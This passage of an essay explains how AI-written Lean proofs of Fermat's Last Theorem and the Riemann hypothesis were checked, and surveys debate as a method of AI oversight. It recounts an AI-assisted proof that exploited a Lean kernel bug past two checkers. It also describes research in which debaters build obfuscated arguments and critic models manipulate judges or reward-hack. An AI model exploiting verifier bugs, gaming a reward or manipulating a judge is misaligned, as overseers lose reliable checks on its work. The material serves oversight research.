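This distinction became practical in December 2026, when Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the abc conjecture with Claude, without using Mochizuki's theory. Weeks earlier, he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026), had defeated mathematicians for 167 years.

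A proof of the abc conjecture by another route removes one possible way of settling the argument over IUT. A disproof would have shown that Mochizuki's proof contained an error. Once the conjecture is proved, a mistake in his reasoning can no longer be found by refuting its conclusion, so Corollary 3.12 can be decided only by examining the step itself. For LANA, that means proving equation 9-1 or showing why it fails.

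## Machine-written proofs that nobody has read in full

The dispute over Mochizuki's theory has lasted because experts read the same step and disagree about it. In 2026 mathematicians also received two proofs written in Lean by AI agents, one of Fermat's Last Theorem and one of the Riemann hypothesis. Hardly anyone disputes these proofs, but nobody has read either from beginning to end.

Autoformalization had become practical only months earlier. Hales starts his list of milestones in September 2025, when the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem with AI, though people had to help whenever the system got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology, produced in two weeks from a standard textbook. In March Math Inc. formalized the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions. The formalization was about 500,000 lines long, roughly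 the length of Flyspeck, which took people 20 work-years.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which Wiles took a year to repair with the help of his former student Richard Taylor. The 129-page proof appeared in 1995, and number theorists have studied it ever since. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, has a five-year grant to formalize a more modern version. In the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), he says he is 99.9% confident in the theorem's proof and most of his colleagues are 100% confident.

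Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to see how far Claude could get with the 1990s proof. According to Anthropic, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together. Peng then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. A run that began there on August 7, 2026 succeeded on August 17.

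Work on Prove2Me is divided into cards, each holding one theorem statement and, eventually, its proof. Each card links to its children, the cards whose statements its proof may assume. An agent could therefore prove a card before anyone had proved its children, and dozens of agents could work at once. The people involved wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem and no other mathematics. They sometimes set priorities, as when Peng asked the agents to finish a theorem by Barry Mazur soon.

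The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening.

A bigger risk was a false statement on a card. It could never be proved, so every card above it would get stuck. Other agents therefore usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account of the run, describes several false statements that got past one reviewer or nearly did.

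One of these was found about ninety minutes before the end. The reviewer had approved a claim about maps into a geometric object whose points can be added, rather like hours on a clock. The claim was that if two maps agree after we multiply all their values by a number r, then the maps are equal. On a twelve-hour clock, doubling 1 gives 2, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is also 2, so two maps that always differ by six hours agree after doubling without being equal. After another agent objected, the reviewer rechecked its argument and found the mistake. That morning, a different lemma had passed one review before another agent refuted it by computing a case that the first reviewer had only argued about.

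These reviewers were copies of the same model, so they might have shared blind spots, although they disagreed in these two cases. A false statement that they all missed would have wasted time, but it could not have made the final theorem false.

### From separate cards to one proof

At about 10 p.m. on August 17, the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. When a person on the team asked whether the whole theorem was now formal, an agent replied that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

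The agent was being careful because Prove2Me compiles each card's proof separately, against only the statements of its children. These 29,511 local checks did not show that the parts fitted together. A parent might assume something slightly different from what its child proves, or a chain of cards might be circular.

To deal with this, the team first recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform. The agents planned to use this recheck to match every proof to the statement on its card, confirm that it used only its declared children and Lean's standard axioms, and make sure that the links contained no circles. The next day the team built everything as a single Lean project, in which the final theorem could rest only on those axioms. The team then ran two outside tools. Comparator confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one in a short reference file, and nanoda, a separate kernel written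 in Rust, accepted every definition and theorem.

Buzzard also checked the result. His own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. He compiled the code and ran comparator, and the check passed.

The proof reads poorly. The agents proved each card in isolation, so they often proved the same result more than once. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The team removed the agents' notes before release because the notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, it had to change a quarter of the proof files.

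The intermediate theorems are also narrower than their names suggest, because the agents proved only the special cases of Mazur's and other people's theorems that the argument needed. Buzzard notes that the main argument covers only prime exponents from 17 up. This is enough, because every exponent above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, an earlier formal proof covers every odd prime below 37, and the exponent 4 is an old and easy case.

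Buzzard judged that mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about Fermat's Last Theorem from the formalization, since it follows the early literature, but he was impressed that AI could formalize thousands of pages in 11 days. He still intends to finish his own project, partly because he promised a document in which people can explore the modern proof.

### The kernel bug

About two weeks before the Fermat run began, Lean accepted a worthless proof of a theorem about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

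On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with the help of AI. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong. Three days after Kumar's release, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False, a statement from which anything follows. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

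The bug was in how the kernel handles new types. A type may refer to itself inside another type, as when a family tree consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees. To process such a definition, the kernel generates a helper type. If the definition contained an argument that nothing in the type's contents used, the kernel dropped it from the helper type before checking it. Somebody could therefore supply an invalid argument and derive False from it. Lean's ordinary interface catches invalid arguments, so only code that sent its definition straight to the kernel could exploit the bug.

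The "disproof" also got past nanoda, which did check that argument. The version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, since fixed, that let this kind of nonsense through. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Hales's argument that n independent checkers all fail with probability pⁿ doesn't cover a system that searches for a proof both checkers will accept, because such a system doesn't produce faulty proofs at random. It needs to find only one combination of bugs that lets a faulty proof past both. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for this part copied the kernel's method.

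Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had let through. He belongs to the Isabelle community and admits that Isabelle has had such bugs too. He compared independent checking to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too. Two days later, de Moura reported some better evidence for second checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system that specializes in security to find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

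The longer-term repair came in October, when de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean now comes with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all. One of the kernels, con-leche, is the checker that Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision in response to the bugs. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction, provided that the set theory used to model Lean's logic is consistent. This proof rules out programming mistakes of the Collatz kind in con-leche itself. A fault in the software that turns its code into a running program could still cause errors, so Lean also includes con-ron, a version written in Rust.

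None of this shows that AI systems cheat this way on their own initiative. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

### Four checks on the Riemann proof

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge's announcement on November 20 was also unusual because it came without a paper. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the text passed 250,000 pages when he tried to get a readable version from Claude, so he released only the Lean code.

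The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on when s is a complex number with real part greater than 1. An extended definition covers the other values of s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function used to study, for example, the primes ending in 7.

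Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had checked the code by the next day. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports four machine checks, each covering something the others could miss.

He began with a full compile, in which Lean processes every file and stops at any invalid inference. All 175,187 files compiled. But a file can compile without proving everything it states. An author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will give a warning and carry on. An author can also declare a hard statement to be an axiom.

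The list of axioms exposes both tricks. Lean can trace everything a theorem depends on, through any number of files, and print the axioms it uses. A "sorry" anywhere along the way appears in the list. Rubinstein's list for the five main theorems contained only the three axioms that Mathlib uses. One makes equivalent statements equal, another allows a choice from any nonempty collection, and the third puts related objects in the same class when we sort objects into classes.

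Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and such a program could in principle alter the compiled files or Lean's memory so that Lean records a theorem its kernel never approved. To check for this, Rubinstein next ran a kernel replay, feeding the contents of every compiled file to the kernel again. The kernel accepted all 175,187.

The last check used nanoda, in case Lean's kernel had another bug. Nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations that the five theorems depend on and found no errors.

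Other people repeated and extended these checks. Sutherland exported the proof as a single file of about 61 gigabytes, which nanoda accepted in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. The copy of con-leche that came with Lean couldn't check the file because it didn't support one type in the proof, but a newer version did. The lean4lean checker accepted every module after Sutherland raised its time limit for five of them. Volunteers in the Lean community ran other kernels written in C# and Java.

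Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Claude also wrote con-leche. The verdicts come from the kernels, not from Claude's opinion of the proof, which matters to a reader who suspects that Claude was checking its own work. Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks, and Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, has no part in the proof.

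### The same theorem in 76,000 lines

Volunteers also tried to shorten the proof. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that they found the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof, and the rest builds the tools it needs. Deleting unused code would have removed about 8% at most, and the trimmed version never compiled.

Rewriting worked much better. On November 25, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the compact edition takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer that already has Mathlib.

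The compact edition had the same five theorem statements as the original, so Rubinstein could run the checks again without anyone comparing the two proofs, and six kernels accepted it the next day. If referees had approved the original by reading it, they would have had to read the new one too.

Jay scales Claude's 250,000 pages down in proportion to the code and gets just under 1,300 pages for a written version of the compact proof. The real figure is probably higher, since compact code packs more into each line. Still, a 1,300-page proof would be about as long as Aschbacher and Smith's work on the quasithin groups, which specialists did read.

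### A checked proof and an understood one

Mathematicians already understand part of the argument. An online atlas, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), reduces the proof to three steps, two of which are fairly easy to follow.

Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the way the primes are distributed. If the zero has real part β, the wave's height at x is roughly x^β, so zeros further to the right make bigger waves. The hard step is to prove a ceiling. For every small ε, certain sums over the primes stay below

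x^(1/2 + 9ε)

everywhere in windows that run from Y to Y^(3/2), for values of Y as large as we like.

Suppose there were a zero with β = 0.6. Its wave repeats each time log x increases by a fixed amount, and log x increases by half of log Y over the window, so the window contains many complete waves when Y is large enough. Near a crest the wave's height is about x^0.6, which eventually exceeds any ceiling of about x^0.5. So no such zero can exist, although a full proof also has to deal with waves from different zeros that partly cancel. The ceiling is enough without a matching floor because a wave that swings down also swings up. The zeta function also has a symmetry that pairs a zero at real part β with one at 1 − β, so if none lies to the right of ½, none of the zeros that matter lies to the left.

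The atlas separates these easier steps from the rest by assuming the ceiling, and Lean has checked them under that assumption. Proving the ceiling takes up most of the code and draws on many branches of number theory.

Rubinstein has tried to write the argument out for people, with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The second draft, from November 22, has 265 pages and covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, and that inequality from thirteen hypotheses stated in classical language. The draft proves none of the thirteen outright. They resemble the black boxes in Topaz's code for Mochizuki's theory, except that each already has a machine-checked proof, though not an account that a number theorist could follow.

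A system may write a formal proof without identifying the argument it used. Early on the sixth day of the Fermat run, after the agents had finished Mazur's theorem, a human reviewer's remark prompted one of them to go back through the completed statements. It concluded that the agents had followed Mazur's 1977 argument, not the 1978 argument that it thought people usually cite.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but he calls this an appeal to authority and says he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it. That is fair, but it also applies to nearly everyone who believes Wiles's proof. Doubtful readers of Wiles, however, could ask a specialist who had mastered the argument. In November 2026 the Riemann proof had no such specialists, and Alpöge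 himself said he had yet to master much of the mathematics around it.

### Questions to ask of AI-written Lean code

Lean's verdict on the Riemann proof was convincing because several people had done all the necessary tests. Buzzard argues on the Xena blog that many claims of the form "the proof is checked in Lean" have not yet had them. His four questions are:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
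2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the standard axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

Rubinstein's machine checks answer the last three questions. A person has to answer the question about the statement, as Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zero shows. Somebody who knows Lean would spot that error in two lines of code, but it would be much harder to spot among thousands.

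Sometimes a paper's Lean code doesn't contain its main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model. Roughly 290 of the results came with Lean code, and Buzzard found that in about 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is impressive but falls short of the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the Lean code proved the full conjecture, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

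OpenAI withdrew three of the papers in the release over a sign error, and none of the three had been formalized. Lean's kernel rejects a step with the wrong sign, which a tired reader might miss.

Similar mismatches turn up in much smaller projects. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to the website's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean. Eight theorems used an axiom that the site had not listed, in some cases only because a new release of Lean had changed how it proves a basic fact.

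Proving a paper's theorem in Lean does not necessarily check the paper's written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks called autoformalization: finding any Lean proof of a given theorem, using the written proof as a guide, and translating the written proof faithfully, step by step. AI systems usually attempt the first, and they can succeed by departing from the written proof wherever it is wrong or vague.

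The main example Bastounis and his colleagues use is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. They found that the formal proof, written in Lean, does not correspond to the written one. The formal theorem still holds, but anyone who wants to learn or reuse the written argument has to check it separately. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that this problem is harder than the halting problem, which is itself unsolvable. The result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't rule out good formal translations of most actual papers.

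### What a person still has to read

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two of the proof's 175,187 files contain the whole claim, so a reader who wants to know what was proved has little to read. One file defines the general statements, and the other proves them by citing theorems elsewhere. The definition of the original hypothesis is in Mathlib and takes two lines. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that any zero of the zeta function other than 1 or a negative even integer has real part ½. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there and Lean assigns it an arbitrary one. A reader should check that the definition excludes no other points, because each extra exception would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

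Even those two lines depend on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which specialists have vetted. When the necessary definitions are not in Mathlib, somebody has to read them too, and the amount to read grows quickly.

| Theorem | Length of the formal proof | What a person has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | one line |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines, later 76,000 | two lines |
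| Classification of finite simple groups | 43 million lines | about 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | statement only | over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib |

The entry for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, comes from a file that Buzzard cites, which only states the conjecture. At 50 lines to a page, the lines a person has to read would fill about 110 pages for the classification and about 200 for the Hodge conjecture. These figures don't depend on the length of the proof. Shortening the Riemann proof by more than 99% did not change the two lines that a person has to read, and adding the definitions of the sporadic groups to Mathlib would make the classification much easier to check without changing its proof.

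## Debate experiments: false arguments with no findable wrong step

A Lean kernel can't check an argument that a drug works or that a company should interview a job applicant. A person has to judge it, and an AI system may write one too long for that person to read. Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that the judge could rely on a second AI system that attacks the first one's argument.

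In a debate experiment, two systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one made the most true and useful statements, and training rewards the winner. Each system gains by attacking the weakest point in the other's case, so the debate should narrow to one small point that the judge can settle.

For example, suppose a debater claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. It has to say how many are in each half, and at least one of its two counts must be wrong. If it correctly gives 15 for the first half but 11 for the second, its opponent challenges the second. The debater then has to split that half too, and after a few more rounds it is claiming that a single number, say 91, is prime. The judge can settle this by dividing 91 by 7. With a million numbers, the debate would take about 20 rounds.

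The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his colleagues proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge who can check only small points can settle questions whose full arguments would be astronomically long. They also ran a small test in which a program had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

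### Physics questions and human debaters

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tried debate with people as both debaters and judges (*Writeup*). They took questions from a book of physics puzzles. One asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

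Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the subject. The team therefore introduced stricter rules:

1. Each debater makes a case of two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters.
2. Each objects to parts of the other's case.
3. Each accepts or contests the objections to its own case.
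4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no contested objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge rules on the last narrow dispute, which decides the whole debate.

Dishonest debaters then took advantage of vague wording. In a puzzle about an iceberg, a debater could switch between counting the air inside as part of "the iceberg" and leaving it out, depending on which claim was under attack. The team responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no information about which claim is under attack, so it can't adjust its answer to suit. AI systems are easy to copy, but for human debaters the team proposed using a teammate who had seen only the early rounds.

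Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She knew that the water must travel equally far from each, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe squirted farther. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake, even though she had made the argument herself.

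Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that dishonest debaters could often produce such obfuscated arguments and that they had no remedy. In their recipe, a debater defending a false claim F chooses a related statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is wrong, but nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. The debater can defend each claim in the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims, exactly one of them wrong. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and 127 of them are true.

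### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and its conclusion is false because one step is wrong. Neither debater knows which step it is. The honest debater may challenge only one step and has to guess, so the challenge has a 1% chance of exposing the error. Otherwise, the judge examines a sound step and rules for the wrong side. In the abc dispute, by contrast, Mochizuki's critics could name the step they rejected.

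The judge cannot easily tell this argument from an honest one with 100 sound steps. Suppose the judge first considers the two equally likely. If the judge checks one random step and finds it sound, the chance that the argument is false drops only from 50% to 49.7%. After 50 sound steps the chance is still 33%, and after 90 it is 9%. The judge would have to read nearly everything, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

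If 30 of the 100 steps were wrong, ten random challenges would expose at least one wrong step more than 97% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted with arguments that are short enough to search, or that hold unless many of their steps are wrong.

A debater can know that an argument contains an error without being able to find it, and arithmetic has simple examples. If 91 were prime, a theorem of Fermat's says that dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors, though they are easy to find. A similar test quickly shows that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, but in 2020 nobody knew how to find its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some X and none above it. The honest debater would know that one of these claims was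 false but would have to find a factor to say which.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge might notice how different the two sides' arguments look. They worried more about the physics arguments, because the honest ones were long and fragile too. Two honest arguments already had about 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the judge would often have needed to be 99% sure of a final claim to side with the right debater.

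### Why a formal proof has nowhere to hide an error

Barnes and Christiano pointed out that anyone who can check every step does not need a clever debate. In a formal proof, a kernel checks every step with little computation, so nobody needs any idea where an error might be.

In principle, a checker doesn't need to read every step of a proof. In 1992 computer scientists proved that any formal proof can be converted into a longer form, called a probabilistically checkable proof, that a checker can test by reading a few random places. The checker accepts every correct proof and rejects any supposed proof of a false statement at least half the time. After 30 independent tests, the chance of accepting a false statement is less than one in a billion.

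The conversion spreads each error over the whole text. For example, the lists 1011 and 1010 differ only in the last place, so comparing one random place has a 1 in 4 chance of revealing the difference. Each list can instead be converted into a table that records, for every possible selection of places, whether the number of 1s in them is odd or even. There are 16 selections, and the two tables disagree on the 8 that include the last place, so comparing one random entry reveals the difference half the time. This is still true for lists of 100 places that differ in only one, where comparing a random place directly would succeed 1% of the time. The table for 100 places would be too long to write out, so practical constructions use more compact codes. They also need extra tests to catch an author who fills in a table that doesn't come from any list.

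This method needs an exact rule for deciding whether a step is valid, such as the rules in a proof assistant's kernel. There is no such rule for deciding whether a medical study is sound, so nobody knows how to convert an argument about a drug in this way.

### Prover-estimator debate

Researchers first tried to deal with obfuscated arguments by requiring debaters to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) does this, and it lets an honest debater win with limited computing power. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument in this form can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

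Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the shortcut and changed what the opponent has to do. One system, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator says how likely that answer is to be right. The higher this probability, the larger the prover's opening reward.
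2. The prover says whether the probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits its claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference, provided it named the right direction. If it named the wrong one, it loses them.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
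5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the estimator's probability is compared with the human's verdict instead.

In the earlier false argument with one wrong step in 100, treated as a single split, the estimator predicts that the conclusion is false and that exactly one step is wrong. It gives each step a 99% chance of being sound. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 3. The prover can then claim that 99% is too low for some step. It gains 0.01 if that step is sound and loses 0.99 if it is not, so its expected gain is zero. The prover can expect to gain only if it can locate the error better than the estimator can, and in an obfuscated argument it cannot.

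However, the estimator can give the same estimates for a true argument. If all 100 steps are sound, the prover gains 0.01 points by picking any one of them, and the estimator loses only that much despite being completely wrong about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and his colleagues therefore need the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. At least 15 of the 60, or a quarter, would have to be flawed to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being flawed, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the flaws tend to occur together. For the chain of 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100, so the argument can be certain to fail even when each step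 has only a 1% chance of being wrong, as the obfuscated argument shows.

They proved that an honest prover does well against any estimator if it has a stable way to split its argument and can answer every subclaim. They also proved that for any dishonest prover, some estimator with not much more computing power keeps the prover's average reward low, whether or not the argument is stable. In a debate with a depth of three and ρ = 4, an honest prover earns at least 1/256 on average, while a prover that answers half the questions wrongly earns at most about half of that. If ρ is 100, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is one hundred-millionth, which is too small to train on.

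The protocol therefore rejects true arguments if the prover can find only fragile ways to make them. Ordinary mathematical proofs are the clearest case, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and his colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use this protocol for the rest. The computation their estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so a real debate would have to split a 100-step argument in several stages.

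The proof of the main theorem in the 2025 preprint was wrong because it relied on a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers corrected the definition and then became coauthors on the July 2026 revision.

In October 2026 the same three, with Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets the opponent either challenge a subclaim, as in the original game, or object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a prover claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so checking one at random finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. If the prover claims only 50, a single false entry is enough to create a majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules the opponent can object to such an argument and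 win, even if the 50 papers do support the conclusion.

This version works for each question, whereas the earlier guarantee held on average over many. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. Stability therefore seems to be a real limit on debate, at least until someone finds structure in human judgments that a protocol could use, as probabilistically checkable proofs use the rules of logic.

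### Tests with language models

The simplest alternative to debate is consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and judges did worse than they did with a debate. In some of these experiments, the judge could not see a long passage used in the task. Debate can help in such cases by showing the judge the relevant evidence, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

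In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate on code, logic and mathematics, with stronger models debating and weaker ones judging. Debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain ability level. In one pair that met this condition, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged, which is not a large gap in ability.

These tests measure how well a judge decides, but Irving and his colleagues wanted to use debate for training, where a system has many chances to learn what fools the judge. In August 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton reported a test of this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained models on competition mathematics, using another model's verdicts as the reward. When one model trained alone, the judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and fell. With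 a second model criticizing each solution, accuracy peaked higher and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers.

The critics also learned to manipulate the judge. They wrote in capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of their visible criticism, accuracy collapsed. The limit fixed that, but it might also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. A solution to a competition problem is usually short enough for a critic to check every line, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that nobody can find.

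*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* describes a way to approximate training with less compute: a model produces several responses, and the experimenters keep the best one. The debaters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, worked on code, visual puzzles and Lean proofs before weaker judges. Choosing the best of ten responses raised accuracy by 20–40%. When this selection began to favor responses that merely fooled the judge, adding rounds of debate helped. But optimizing both debaters worked no better than optimizing one against an unchanging critic. In these settings, most of the benefit came from having a critic at all.

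Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train models in prover-estimator debate. Both roles started from the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and debated questions about long reading passages, with a stronger model judging the final claims. The estimator was trained with a penalty on the squared difference between its probabilities and the truth, but its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover hardly changed and mostly lost points. In a sample debate with a version three times the size, the subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level although it could read the passage. A model eight times the size of the original did no better in 120 rounds of training over four days.

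Guan and Hou attribute the failed training to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn through training. The models were also very weak for 2026, so the result is poor evidence about stronger ones. It does show that the theorem assumes the estimator already has the skill of giving sensible probabilities for loosely worded claims. Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments, because the training had failed even without them.

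### Splitting the judge's work

Other experiments have no opponent and only divide up what the judge has to decide. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026), this helped a judge that had too much to decide at once. When a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 22 questions together, its agreement with experts was 0.340. Agreement rose steadily to 0.416 as the groups shrank to one question each. Two stronger models gained little or nothing. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.470 on all the questions together and between 0.435 and 0.467 on smaller groups. In a separate test on legal tasks, even the strongest model began to agree less with lawyers at around 20 criteria per call.

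Splitting an argument into parts helps less when the judge finds the individual questions hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one AI system reveals about whether another is scheming. Experts may disagree about that even after all the easier questions have been separated out. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true for research of this kind.

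Splitting a task into pieces can also leave out the question that matters. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a study in which researchers broke tasks into subtasks and delegated those. This helped with fact-checking and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks covered what a conversation was about, but none involved checking whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

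## What separates the proofs that could be checked from those that stalled

Debate fails when an argument contains a wrong step that nobody can find. The proofs that people and machines have tried to check in parts mostly ran into other problems.

| Case | Who checked | Division of the work | Exact interfaces? | Time | Problems found | Left to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler, 1998 proof | Twelve referees | Five papers plus programs | Partly; definitions differed between papers | About four years | No errors, but no certificate | Code that no referee had read in full |
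| Kepler, Flyspeck | HOL Light and Isabelle | Text, graphs, inequalities, linear programs | Yes | Eleven years | One gap in the 1998 proof, hundreds of small errors | Two kernels and a hand translation |
| Classification, original articles | Journal referees, one article at a time | By type of group | Often not | Decades | Two missing cases | Experts' memories |
| Classification, Axiom | Lean | 108 milestones, about 380 tasks | Yes | 24 days | 34 noteworthy discrepancies | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
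| abc, Mochizuki's proof | Journal referees, two critics, then LANA | Four papers | Not at the disputed step | 14 years so far | One disputed step | That step |
| Fermat in Lean | Lean and nanoda | 29,511 cards | Yes | 11 days | Several false draft statements | One line and the kernels |
| Riemann in Lean | Several kernels | 175,187 files | Yes | One day for the first checks | None | Two lines, Mathlib's definitions and the kernels |

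The times are only roughly comparable, because those for Axiom and Fermat include writing the formal proof, while the time for Riemann covers only the checking.

### Seven explanations, from weakest to strongest

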